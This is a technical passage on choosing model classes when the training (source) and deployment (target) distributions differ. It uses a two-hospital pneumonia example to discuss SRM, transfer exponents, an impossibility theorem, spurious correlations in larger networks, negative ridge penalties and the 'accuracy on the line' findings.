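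The most similar method that has been tested in experiments prunes classification trees, which divide the inputs into cells and predict one label per cell. In *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift*, Galbraith and Kpotufe (2023) choose the cell size by intersecting confidence intervals. This is practical because a sample of size $n$ requires only about $\log n$ cell sizes, whereas they describe earlier nearest-neighbour versions as computationally impractical. They report clear improvements over cross-validation on real data. However, their method assumes covariate shift and combines a large source sample with a few labelled target cases, so its results don't show how well the source-only rule would work.

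Hanneke and Kpotufe also use confidence sets, for a single model class with both source and target data. They call their procedures mostly theoretical but identify linear regression with squared error as one tractable case. There, each confidence set is convex, so standard optimisation methods can find a point in the intersection of several sets.

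## Can any procedure find the class that is best for the target?

No procedure that uses only source data can always find the class with the smallest bound on target risk. Hanneke and colleagues prove this with a family of sources and targets on which every learner can fail, although a learner given the index of the right class would succeed. Some of SRM's shortfall is therefore unavoidable for any method that uses only hospital A's cases.

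### A bound for every class

The target bound in the previous section concerned the source-optimal class, but every class has a bound of the same form. If hospital A fixes $H_i$ in advance and minimises training error within it, the excess target risk is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\phi(i)=\underbrace{\mathcal E_Q(h^*_{P,i})}_{\text{permanent loss}}+\underbrace{C_i\Big(\frac{d_i}{n_P}\Big)^{1/((2-\beta_i)\rho_i)}}_{\text{conversion loss}} .$$

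Here $\beta_i$ is the noise parameter, now measured within $H_i$ and against the best source model in that class. The transfer-best class is the one with the smallest $\phi(i)$. This class depends on the sample size as well as on the two hospitals, because more source data reduces the conversion loss but does not change the permanent loss.

A class larger than $H_{i_P^*}$ never has a better bound, at least when each class has a single best source model. The larger class has the same permanent loss, its VC dimension is at least as large, and its transfer exponent and noise parameter are no better.

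The classes below $H_{i_P^*}$ have no such ordering. Each has a different best source model, and its exponent measures distance from that model. Both the permanent loss and the exponent can rise or fall from one class to the next, so the transfer-best class can be $H_{i_P^*}$ or any class below it.

### Networks that transfer worse as they get wider

Hanneke and colleagues show that these trade-offs can occur in their one-dimensional threshold networks, where $H_i$ allows at most $i$ decision boundaries. For any sequence of exponents that starts at 1 or above and never decreases, they construct a source and a target for which $\rho_i$ equals the $i$-th exponent.

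The construction has $L$ boundaries, equally spaced between 0 and 1 and the same at both hospitals. Hospital B's scores are spread evenly. At hospital A, the density near boundary $i$ is proportional to the distance from it raised to the power $\rho_i-1$, so patients become rare near each boundary. Later boundaries also get much less weight overall, so the best source rule in $H_i$ uses only the first $i$ boundaries.

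With three boundaries, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the diagnosis changes at each one. The best source rule in $H_1$ has its boundary at 0.25, so at hospital B it is wrong for everyone between 0.5 and 0.75. The best rule in $H_2$ is right about those patients but wrong for everyone above 0.75. Both have a permanent loss of 0.25, and the best rule in $H_3$ has none. (The paper describes the loss as strictly decreasing. With alternating diagnoses, it falls only at every other step.)

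A second construction moves hospital B's boundaries to 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 and leaves hospital A unchanged. Each of the three best source rules then misdiagnoses exactly 37.5% of B's patients, so only the conversion loss distinguishes the classes. The table gives $\phi(i)$ for both constructions with exponents 1, 2 and 4. The constants and $\beta_i$ are set to 1, since the labels contain no noise.

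| Boundaries allowed | Exponent | Same boundaries, 100 cases | Same boundaries, 10,000 cases | Shifted boundaries, 100 cases | Shifted boundaries, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.395 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.423 | 0.267 | 0.548 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.447 | 0.141 | 0.822 | 0.516 |

When the hospitals share their boundaries, $H_1$ is transfer-best with 100 source cases and $H_3$ with 10,000. The true constants would move the crossover, probably to a much larger sample. When the boundaries differ, $H_1$ remains transfer-best however much data hospital A collects, but the source-optimal class is still $H_3$. As its sample grows, a method designed to find the source-optimal class therefore moves towards a class with a worse bound. Even the transfer-best class need not be good, since $H_1$ has a permanent loss of 0.375.

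Hanneke and colleagues also consider ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. With a direct linear connection from input to output, $i$ such units can express exactly the rules with at most $i+1$ boundaries, so the same trade-offs occur as with threshold units.

### What an oracle needs to know

An oracle procedure needs only the index of the transfer-best class to achieve the smallest $\phi(i)$ in the hierarchy, up to constant and logarithmic factors. It uses no target data and returns any model from that class's surviving set, as defined in the previous section.

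The oracle doesn't need to know the exponents or the permanent losses. In the three-boundary example, telling hospital A to use one boundary would be enough. The theorem holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$, and it also applies when hospital B sends labelled cases.

### Four targets behind one source sample

The impossibility theorem uses a hierarchy of only four rules. $H_1$ contains two thresholds, "pneumonia above 2/3" and "pneumonia above 5/9". $H_2$ adds two intervals, "pneumonia between 1/9 and 1/3" and "pneumonia between 1/9 and 4/9". Both classes have a VC dimension of 1, so complexity gives no reason to prefer either.

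The two thresholds give different results only for scores between 5/9 and 2/3 (the upper grey zone), and the two intervals only for scores between 1/3 and 4/9 (the lower grey zone). The table below describes the hospitals for $n_P=10{,}000$, with an exponent of 4 for one class and 1 for the other.

| Scores | Share at A | Diagnosis at A | Share at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 to 1/3 | 1/3 | pneumonia | 0.021 |
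| Lower grey zone | 1/320,000 | same in both zones | 0.042 or 1/320,000 |
| 4/9 to 5/9 | about 5/12 | healthy | 0.916 |
| Upper grey zone | 1/320,000 | same in both zones | 1/320,000 or 0.042 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1/4 | pneumonia | 0.021 |

Hospital A doesn't know whether the patients in the grey zones have pneumonia, though the answer is the same in both zones and at both hospitals. It also doesn't know which zone is common at hospital B. Each question has two possible answers, so there are four possible versions of the problem.

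The intervals miss the pneumonia cases above 2/3, which make up a quarter of hospital A's patients, and the thresholds miss those below 1/3, which make up a third. The source-optimal class is therefore $H_2$ in all four versions. But at hospital B, the correct diagnoses for these two outer groups vary between versions. Hanneke and colleagues choose these diagnoses so that the better threshold and the better interval always have the same target risk, and no other rule in the hierarchy does better. Neither class then has any permanent loss, and the classes differ only in their exponents.

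The exponents matter when a learner picks the wrong rule from a pair. Picking the wrong threshold adds the upper grey zone's share of B's patients to the target risk, and picking the wrong interval adds the lower zone's share:

| Grey zone common at B | Cost of the wrong threshold | Cost of the wrong interval | Transfer-best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1/320,000 | 0.042 | $H_1$ |
| Upper | 0.042 | 1/320,000 | $H_2$ |

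There is about a 94% chance that none of hospital A's 10,000 patients falls in either grey zone, in which case the sample looks the same in all four versions. SRM picks an interval because intervals have fewer training errors, but nothing in the data indicates which one. In one version, the lower zone is common at B and SRM's interval misclassifies it, so its excess target risk is 0.042. A learner that always chose thresholds would have the same excess risk in a version where the upper zone is common.

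An oracle told to use $H_1$ can choose either threshold, and an oracle told to use $H_2$ can choose either interval. Either oracle may pick the wrong one of its two rules, but this adds at most 1/320,000 to its risk. The increase for the unlucky adaptive learner is about 13,000 times as large.

### Leaving the hierarchy doesn't help

A learner might try to avoid the choice by building a rule that belongs to neither class. The rule could label patients in both grey zones healthy and give the outer groups any diagnosis. If the patients in the grey zones are ill, this rule misses all of them. A rule that labels patients in one of the zones ill fails in a version where that zone is common at B and its patients are healthy.

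Checking the possibilities shows that any rule that gives each of the five groups a single diagnosis has an excess target risk of at least 0.021 in at least one of the four versions. The proof by Hanneke and colleagues also covers rules that split a group, for example by calling half of a grey zone ill. Splitting can reduce the worst-case excess risk, but never below about 0.005 here, which is an eighth of the common zone's share.

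### The theorem and its constants

For general exponents $\rho_a>\rho_b\ge 1$, each grey zone has a source share of $1/(32n_P)$. Its target share is that number raised to the power $1/\rho_a$ if the zone is common at B, and to the power $1/\rho_b$ if it is rare. The smallest $\phi(i)$ is then $n_P^{-1/\rho_b}$ and the largest is $n_P^{-1/\rho_a}$. The theorem says that for every learner $\hat h$, at least one of the four versions satisfies

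$$\Pr\Big[\mathcal E_Q(\hat h)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{256}\,\max_i\phi(i)\Big]\;\ge\;\tfrac18 .$$

The probability comes from averaging over the four versions, with one picked at random. The grey zones stay empty with probability at least 7/8. When they do, the learner's rule is bad in at least one version, and that version has a 1/4 chance of being the one picked. The learner therefore fails with probability at least 7/32. The theorem uses the weaker bound of 1/8.

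These constants make the general formula much weaker than the example. With 10,000 source cases and exponents of 4 and 1, the formula guarantees a loss of only about 0.0004, compared with an oracle bound of 0.0001. With a million cases, the guaranteed loss is about 120 times the oracle bound. The ratio can grow without limit, which is what Hanneke and colleagues mean by an arbitrary gap.

The theorem also allows a few labelled target cases if they too will probably miss the grey zones. The condition is $(1/(32n_P))^{1/\rho_a}\le 1/(32n_Q)$. With 10,000 source cases, this allows up to 17 target cases when $\rho_a=2$ but none when $\rho_a=4$, because the common grey zone is then too large to miss reliably.

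In the version where $H_2$ has the larger exponent, $\phi(i_P^*)$ is also the largest $\phi(i)$, so the lower bound matches the confidence-set rule's guarantee up to constant and logarithmic factors. No adaptive procedure can have a generally better guarantee than $\phi(i_P^*)$. A procedure can still do better on particular targets. For example, a learner that always prefers thresholds does better when only the lower grey zone is common.

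### How much the worst case proves

In the theorem, the sample size is fixed first, and Hanneke and colleagues then make the grey zones too rare for a sample of that size. If the two hospitals instead stay fixed and A goes on to collect 3.2 million cases, it can expect about ten patients in each zone. It would then learn the right diagnosis, and either class would work.

Permanent losses can create a gap that more source data never closes, as in the earlier example with two possible scores. Unknown exponents are also enough to make a learner fail, as in the grey-zone construction.

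The theorem describes a worst case, in which a group of patients is almost absent at A but makes up 4% of cases at B. It doesn't estimate how often real problems look like this. Its four-rule hierarchy is also artificial, though a variant covers the class of all thresholds and a larger class that adds all intervals. The variant applies only to learners that choose a rule from the hierarchy, and its constant is 1/64 instead of 1/256.

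Unlabelled X-rays from hospital B would solve the problem in the grey-zone construction, according to a short calculation that is not in the paper. The common zone contains 4.2% of B's patients, so 100 X-rays would include at least one from that zone with a probability of about 98.6%. Hospital A would then know which zone is common and could choose the class accordingly. Unlabelled X-rays wouldn't help in the two-score example.

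The gap in the grey-zone construction comes from having to choose between classes whose exponents are unknown. Label noise does not cause it, since all the labels are noiseless. Learning from another distribution does not explain it alone either, because Hanneke and Kpotufe show in *Help Me Help You* that, for a single fixed class, adaptive procedures can match the oracle's rates with no prior knowledge of how source and target are related.

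### Assumptions that could narrow the gap

Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether further conditions on the hierarchy would make the gap smaller or easier to control. No general answer for nested classes seems to have appeared since, but a simple condition shows that it is possible. Suppose every class has the same exponent $\rho$, noise parameter $\beta$ and constant, and the permanent loss never rises on the way up to $i_P^*$. Then for every class $H_i$ below $i_P^*$,

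$$\phi(i_P^*)\;\le\;\Big(\frac{d_{i_P^*}}{d_i}\Big)^{1/((2-\beta)\rho)}\phi(i).$$

If the VC dimensions are 100 and 2, with $\rho=2$ and $\beta=1$, the source-optimal class's bound is at most about seven times the best bound, whatever the sample size. This follows directly from the definition of $\phi$ and is not a published theorem. Hospital A would have to use medical knowledge to justify the condition, because its own data can't confirm that the exponents are equal.

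Causal knowledge can play a similar role. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) studies linear regression in which the candidates are sets of input variables instead of nested classes. In its skin cancer example, researchers know that predictions from the causes of the disease carry over to another population, but they don't know whether this would still hold if they added one of its symptoms as an input. Causal knowledge then leaves two candidates, and researchers can't choose between them without target data. Even with unlimited source data, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate if its advantage in target risk is too small relative to the number of labelled target cases.

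In *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, Chen and Feng (2026) assume a particular relation between source and target, under which the source's decision boundary may be tilted relative to the target's. Let $s$ be the strength of the source signal that points in the target's direction, and let $\tau$ be the largest possible tilt. Then $n_P$ source cases are worth about $n_P s^2/(1+n_P\tau^2)$ target cases, up to constants. With $s=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, 10,000 source cases are worth about 25 target cases, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 25. The direction of the tilt remains uncertain because it can't be learned from source data. Their adaptive method comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate without being given $s$ or $\tau$, but it uses labelled target cases to check its decisions.

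Similar gaps occur when a learner has to choose between sources. *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Chakraborty and Maity, 2026) defines the cost of adaptation as the smallest worst-case ratio between the error of a method that doesn't know how biased each source is and the error of an oracle that does. In the paper's parameter-estimation problem, this ratio is at most logarithmic with one source but can be large with two. In the grey-zone construction, the gap is large even with one source, because the learner has to choose a class.

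Knowing a ranking can be enough in both settings. The model-selection oracle needs only to know which class has the smallest $\phi(i)$. For learning from many related tasks, *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) proves that a gap can persist however large the sample from each task, if there are enough tasks. In the earlier version of this result, a learner can avoid the gap if it knows how the tasks rank by transfer exponent, even if it doesn't know the exponents.

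## Does the target call for a simpler or a richer class than the source?

The target can require either a simpler or a richer class than the source. In experiments on images, larger networks had a lower average error but a higher error on rare groups, so a target made up of one such group would need a smaller network. In linear regression, the best penalty for the target can be larger or smaller than the best one for the source, and can even be negative. Regularising more whenever a shift seems likely is therefore not a safe rule.

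The best class for hospital B can be richer than the one SRM selects, even though the bounds of Hanneke and colleagues generally don't improve beyond the source-optimal class, $H_{i_P^*}$. With limited data, SRM often selects a class well below $H_{i_P^*}$, so a richer class can still be no larger than $H_{i_P^*}$.

### Larger networks and rare groups

A spurious feature is an input that helps predict the label in most of the source data but misleads elsewhere. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied two image datasets with such features. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and very few of the blond people are men.

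Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The researchers measured a model's error in each group and recorded the highest, called the worst-group error. This equals the target risk when $Q$ contains only the group on which the model does worst.

They weighted each training image in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that rare groups counted as much as common ones. They also varied the size of the model. For CelebA, they trained a convolutional network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained a logistic regression on 1 to 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed, pre-trained network.

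| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | width 1 | 90 random features |
| Its worst-group training error | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Its worst-group test error | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst-group test error of large models with no training errors | rises above 60% | at least 42.4% |

Average test error instead fell as the models grew, so validation on ordinary source data would have favoured the large models.

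Sagawa and colleagues explain the pattern by memorisation. They reproduced it with 3,000 artificial points, of which 90% belonged to groups where the spurious feature matched the label. Each point had 100 noisy core inputs that depended on the label and 100 much cleaner inputs that depended on the spurious feature. A rough count from these settings, which is not in the paper, shows what a large model has to memorise to reach zero training error:

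- If it relies on the core inputs, their average points to the wrong label about 16% of the time, so it must memorise about 480 points.
- If it relies on the spurious inputs, it must memorise only the 300 points in the rare groups.

The researchers propose that training steers large models towards the solution that requires less memorisation, which here is the one that relies on the spurious inputs. A small model can't memorise the rare points, and their large weights mean that mistakes on them add a lot to the training loss, so it has to use the core inputs. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equally large, relying on the spurious inputs would have meant memorising 1,500 points, and large models then did better than small ones.

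Their theorem makes the argument precise for a linear classifier with one core input, one spurious input and many pure noise inputs, which the model can use to memorise individual points. Among all the classifiers that fit every training point with a fixed margin, training approaches the one with the smallest weights. Let $n$ be the number of training points, $n_{\min}$ the number in the rare groups and $\sigma^2$ the typical squared length of a point's noise inputs. For constants $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\gamma_3$, some classifier that ignores the core input has

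$$\|w\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},\qquad\text{while every classifier that ignores the spurious input has}\qquad \|w\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2}.$$

If $n_{\min}$ is a small enough fraction of $n$, the classifier that ignores the core input has the smaller weights. The theorem also covers all classifiers in between, and shows that the worst-group error is at least 2/3 with enough noise inputs. With no noise inputs and unlimited data, it can be below 1/4. The setting is extreme, since the rare groups make up at most one point in 2,001.

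### Why a smaller class alone would not have helped

Hospital A usually can't use the weights, because it doesn't know which patients belong to which group. Without them, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% for CelebA and about 44% for Waterbirds. Stronger weight decay helped large models trained with weights, but not the unweighted models. SRM minimises the unweighted training error, so a heavier penalty probably wouldn't have helped the rare groups.

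For the same target, the best model size also depends on how one prepares the source data. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images at random until all four groups were equally large, which left 3.4% of the CelebA data. Larger models then had lower average and worst-group error. A large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network that worked best with weighting. The two networks had about the same average error.

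*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) presents a way to find the rare cases without group labels. After training, Kumar applies a fixed perturbation to every training input and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions change far more often for cases that contradict the spurious feature, which is consistent with the model having memorised them one by one. Rebalancing the data with the detected cases raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. The method needs some examples of the rare group in the source data, so it couldn't help with a kind of patient that hospital A has never seen.

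Even with group labels, a few examples may not be enough to choose a model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the rare groups had only two samples each in all but one dataset. Accuracy averaged over the groups in the validation data was too optimistic and sometimes led to the choice of the wrong hyperparameters. A model that guesses at random between two labels gets both samples right a quarter of the time, so a long search will find several models that do so by chance.

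Training that improves accuracy on misleading cases can also reduce it on ordinary ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models with a growing share of images with spurious cues. Accuracy rose on kinds of spurious cue absent from the training set and fell on images without spurious cues. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of image is in the target.

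### Wider networks on coloured digits

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of width when the spurious feature changes completely between source and target in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. They divided images of handwritten digits into five domains of about 1,200 images each. In each domain, they assigned a random colour to each digit, so colour predicted the digit perfectly within a domain but was useless in a new one.

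In one experiment, the same type of network was trained at six widths, with a penalty that discouraged its last hidden layer from encoding which domain an image came from. Wider networks fitted the training domains better. However, a simple classifier could more easily tell unseen domains from training domains using that layer's output, so the wider networks were less invariant.

This is weaker evidence for small models than the results on rare groups, because invariance is not the same as accuracy. Across models on the coloured digits, the correlation between this lack of invariance and error on unseen domains was only 0.4 to 0.5. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from five hospitals, the two were uncorrelated.

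In one of their experiments on Camelyon17, less regularisation even gave lower error. They kept the features of a pre-trained network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. Removing weight decay lowered the error from 13.8% to 9.7% at one unseen hospital and from 7.7% to 7.0% at another. Training a whole network from scratch gave errors of 16.4% and 28.7%. The most accurate model thus had few trainable parameters and no penalty on them, so it is hard to call it simply more or less regularised than the others.

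### When the best penalty is negative

Ridge regression allows an exact comparison between the best source penalty and the best target penalty. It predicts a number from $p$ inputs and minimises squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. If $X$ contains the inputs of the $n_P$ source cases and $y$ their outcomes, the fitted coefficients for a positive penalty $\lambda$ are

$$\hat\beta_\lambda=\arg\min_b\Big[\frac{\|y-Xb\|^2}{n_P}+\lambda\|b\|^2\Big]=\Big(\frac{X^\top X}{n_P}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\frac{X^\top y}{n_P}.$$

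A larger $\lambda$ restricts the coefficients to a smaller class. The formula on the right also works for moderately negative $\lambda$ if we invert the matrix only in the directions that the data cover. The coefficients are then larger than with no penalty.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, calculate the target risk when $p$ and $n_P$ are both large and their ratio $\varphi=p/n_P$ is fixed. Suppose $\varphi>1$, so there are more inputs than cases, and the source inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The true coefficients $\beta$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ are the same at both hospitals, as under covariate shift. Let $\Sigma_0$ be the covariance matrix of the target inputs and $\bar s$ their average variance. The best target penalty is then negative if

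$$\beta^\top\Sigma_0\beta\;>\;\bar s\,\Big[\|\beta\|^2+\Big(\frac{\varphi}{\varphi-1}\Big)^3\sigma^2\Big].$$

The left-hand side measures how much the predictable part of the outcome varies among target patients. It has to exceed the amount expected if the target inputs varied equally in all directions, and the required margin grows with the noise.

Suppose hospital A predicts a lung-function score from 2,000 measurements on 1,000 patients, so $\varphi=2$. Let $\|\beta\|^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$. Hospital B's patients differ from A's only in their variance along the one combination of measurements that predicts the score. Since there are 2,000 measurements, this difference hardly affects the average variance across them, which stays at about 1. The right-hand side of the condition is $1+8\times0.1=1.8$.

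The table below shows the risk for three versions of hospital B, calculated with the formula of Patil and colleagues. Risk here is squared error beyond the unavoidable noise.

| Variance at B along the predictive combination | Best penalty | Share of the true signal kept | Target risk with the best penalty | Target risk with A's best penalty (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.2 | 43% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
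| 4 | −0.10 | 57% | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| 1/4 | 4.6 | 14% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

With twice as many measurements as patients, even the fit without a penalty recovers only about half of the signal, and a positive penalty shrinks it further. When the variance along the predictive combination is 4, the same missing signal adds four times as much error as at hospital A, while random errors in the other directions add the same amount. Accepting more random error to recover more signal is then worthwhile. When the variance is 1/4, the missing signal matters little and heavy shrinkage helps. Hospital A's data have the same distribution in all three rows.

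Covariate shift doesn't always change the best penalty. If the true coefficients are random with no preferred direction, the best penalty on average is $\varphi\sigma^2/\mathbb E\|\beta\|^2$, whatever the distribution of target inputs. Hospital A can then tune the penalty on its own data and get the right value for B. Patil and colleagues consider this assumption about the coefficients generally unrealistic. They also prove that with fewer inputs than cases, the best penalty under covariate shift is never negative.

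When the relation between inputs and outcome changes, the best penalty can be negative even if there are fewer inputs than cases. For example, if a measurement has twice the effect at hospital B as at hospital A, the coefficients learned at A are too small for B, and a positive penalty shrinks them further.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows that the best penalty does not always rise or fall steadily as the shift grows. Patil and colleagues fitted ridge regressions to 64 training images to predict the digit's value, then removed more and more digits from the test set.

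| Digits missing from the test set | Best penalty |
|---|---|
| none | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 |

They suggest that removing the ones made the signal less aligned with the directions in which the test images varied. From the first four rows alone, one would have predicted an even more negative penalty for the fifth. All of these penalties are oracle choices because finding them requires knowing the target risk, and the paper proposes no method for tuning the penalty without it.

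### Theory in favour of larger models

Larger models can also be safer under shift. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) proves that, in linear regression on random features of the inputs, adding parameters never increases the target error under covariate shift once the model has more than it needs to fit the data. In the limit of infinitely many parameters, the best penalty no longer depends on the shift.

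The theorem doesn't contradict the results on rare groups, because it assumes covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same. In the artificial data of Sagawa and colleagues, the spurious inputs point to one label in the source as a whole and to the opposite label in a target made up of the rare groups, so moving to that target changes the labelling rule. When the researchers replaced the spurious inputs with noise, the largest models again had the lowest worst-group error.

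Other results depend on the directions along which the target inputs vary. Large models can sometimes fit every noisy training label and still predict well on new source cases, which is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) studies sources in which a few directions account for most of the variation. If the target inputs vary mainly along the same directions, the excess target risk also shrinks to zero as the sample grows. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) proves that under a large enough shift in the inputs, the excess target risk does not shrink to zero even when source risk is nearly optimal. The paper still argues that using larger models and averaging several of them can reduce the target loss.

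### When source and target accuracy rise together

Hospital A could ignore all these cases if models that did better on the source also did better on the target. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this is often true. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to deep networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. Both axes used the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of datasets the points lay almost on a straight line:

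| Source and target | Models | Share of variance explained by the line ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version (small photographs) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and a newly collected version (large photographs) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from earlier and later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in different places, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

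On CIFAR-10, models of different sizes and with different regularisation stayed on the same linear trend between source and target accuracy. When a source and target follow such a trend, choosing a class by source validation also works well for the target, although target accuracy can still be much lower than source accuracy.

Camelyon17, the example closest to hospitals A and B, was an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at an unseen hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread stayed wide when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced but didn't remove it.

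Higher source accuracy can also go with lower target accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which the models with the best target accuracy had somewhat lower source accuracy than other models. They point out that researchers who select models by source accuracy will never see this, because they discard those models before testing them on the target. The selection rule matters so much that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, regard any method for unseen domains as incomplete if it doesn't specify how to select a model.

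*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy labels, together with nuisance features (inputs that have nothing to do with the label), can be enough to make the correlation negative. A flexible model can fit a wrongly labelled patient by putting weight on a nuisance feature. If that feature hardly varies at hospital A, the weight does little harm there, but it can change many predictions at a hospital where the feature varies widely.

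### What the benchmarks leave out

Two 2025 papers question whether we can learn much about spurious features from the straight lines. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks show a line because their targets don't contain a harmful change in the spurious feature. Such benchmarks can't be used to test whether a model would stay accurate under that kind of change.

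Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found a related problem within the targets. Their method searches a target dataset for coherent subsets on which the line breaks down, and it found such subsets in widely used benchmarks. An invented example shows how an average can hide them. Suppose 10% of hospital B's patients have metal implants:

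| Model | Accuracy at A | At B, no implant | At B, implant | At B, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 75% | 60% | 73.5% |
| Medium | 85% | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| Large | 90% | 85% | 40% | 80.5% |

Across the three models, overall accuracy at B increases linearly with accuracy at A. But for a clinic that treats only patients with implants, the ranking is reversed, and the model that is most accurate at A is the least accurate.

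### A correlation is not a guarantee for one choice

Even a near-perfect correlation may not be enough to choose between two similar classes. Much of the correlation across thousands of models comes from the difference between very bad and very good ones, but hospital A usually has to choose between candidates that are all fairly good.

Suppose target accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the probit scale. With an $R^2$ of 0.99, a typical model lies 0.08 from the line, which is about 1.4 percentage points at an accuracy of 90%. If the line predicts that one class will be one point more accurate than another on the target, the other class will be more accurate about 31% of the time, assuming independent and normally distributed deviations. The 0.8 is invented, but the predicted ranking is unreliable whenever the expected difference between candidates is smaller than the scatter around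 the line.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) separates these two sources of variation in fine-tuned language models. It treats the tendency of better models to do better everywhere as trivial and removes it statistically, then tests whether the remaining differences on one target agree with those on another. Hospital A would need to predict these remaining differences when two classes do equally well on its own data.

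A correlation also describes only the pairs of datasets on which somebody has measured it. Checking whether a new pair follows a line normally takes labelled target cases, and hospital A could use those to compare its candidates directly. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict target accuracy without target labels. These methods failed when the target had a different mix of subgroups defined by a strong spurious correlation. On subgroups without a strong spurious correlation, the predicted and actual rankings of models agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

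## When is source data enough for a target guarantee?

Source data are enough when an assumption about the shift rules out every target on which a model with low source risk would do badly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, such a model can fail because the source doesn't cover the target's inputs, because the target's labels follow a different rule, or because the model relies on a shortcut that works only in the source. An assumption that rules out these failures should be testable, plausible or enforced by how people collect the data. Hospital A's own cases can test very little of it, because the assumption is partly about $Q$.

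The assumption often changes the guarantee without changing the method. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that, with a single fixed class and no target data, minimising training error already achieves the weak modulus, the best target guarantee that low source risk alone can give.

### A bounded density ratio

Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the scores at hospitals A and B. The density ratio $r(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ is how many times as common the score $x$ is at B as at A. Assume that covariate shift holds, that $r(x)$ never exceeds some number $r_{\max}$, and that the hierarchy contains the best possible classifier $h^*$, which gives every score its more likely diagnosis.

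For any rule $h$, let $g_h(x)$ be the extra probability of a wrong diagnosis at score $x$ from using $h$ instead of $h^*$. Under covariate shift, $g_h(x)$ is the same at both hospitals. It is never negative, because no rule beats $h^*$ at any score. Therefore

$$\mathcal E_Q(h)=\mathbb E_Q[g_h(x)]=\mathbb E_P[r(x)\,g_h(x)]\le r_{\max}\,\mathbb E_P[g_h(x)]=r_{\max}\,\mathcal E_P(h).$$

If $r_{\max}=5$ and the source excess risk is 0.02, the target excess risk is at most 0.10. Hanneke and Kpotufe point out that the transfer exponent here is 1, with a constant of $r_{\max}$.

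Under these assumptions, SRM does control target risk. The inequality covers every rule in every class, so multiplying SRM's oracle inequality by $r_{\max}$ gives a target guarantee whichever class SRM selects. Over-selection is then much less harmful. In the earlier example, a needless tenth boundary added 0.002 to the source risk but 0.5 to the target risk, although the ratio was only 5. The covariate shift assumption failed there, because B's patients above 0.9 were all healthy. If they had the same 49% chance of pneumonia as A's patients above 0.9, the mistake would have added only 0.01 to the risk at B.

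To guarantee a target excess risk of 0.10, hospital A has to reach a source excess risk of 0.02. With noisy labels, this takes about 25 times as many cases as hospital B would need for the same guarantee from its own data.

Hospital A can't verify the assumptions from its own cases. Checking the ratio requires X-rays from hospital B, and checking covariate shift also requires their diagnoses. Hospital A can partly test the assumption about the hierarchy, since it may find that a richer class does better, but it can't rule out that something outside the hierarchy would do better still. The way the data are collected can guarantee the limit on the ratio. If hospital B's patients are a random sample from a group that makes up a fifth of hospital A's patients, the ratio can't exceed 5.

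### Where the bound fails

The inequality fails if the hierarchy doesn't contain $h^*$. In the earlier metal implant example, $r_{\max}$ is 100. The best one-boundary rule has zero source excess risk within its class but is wrong for every patient at hospital B.

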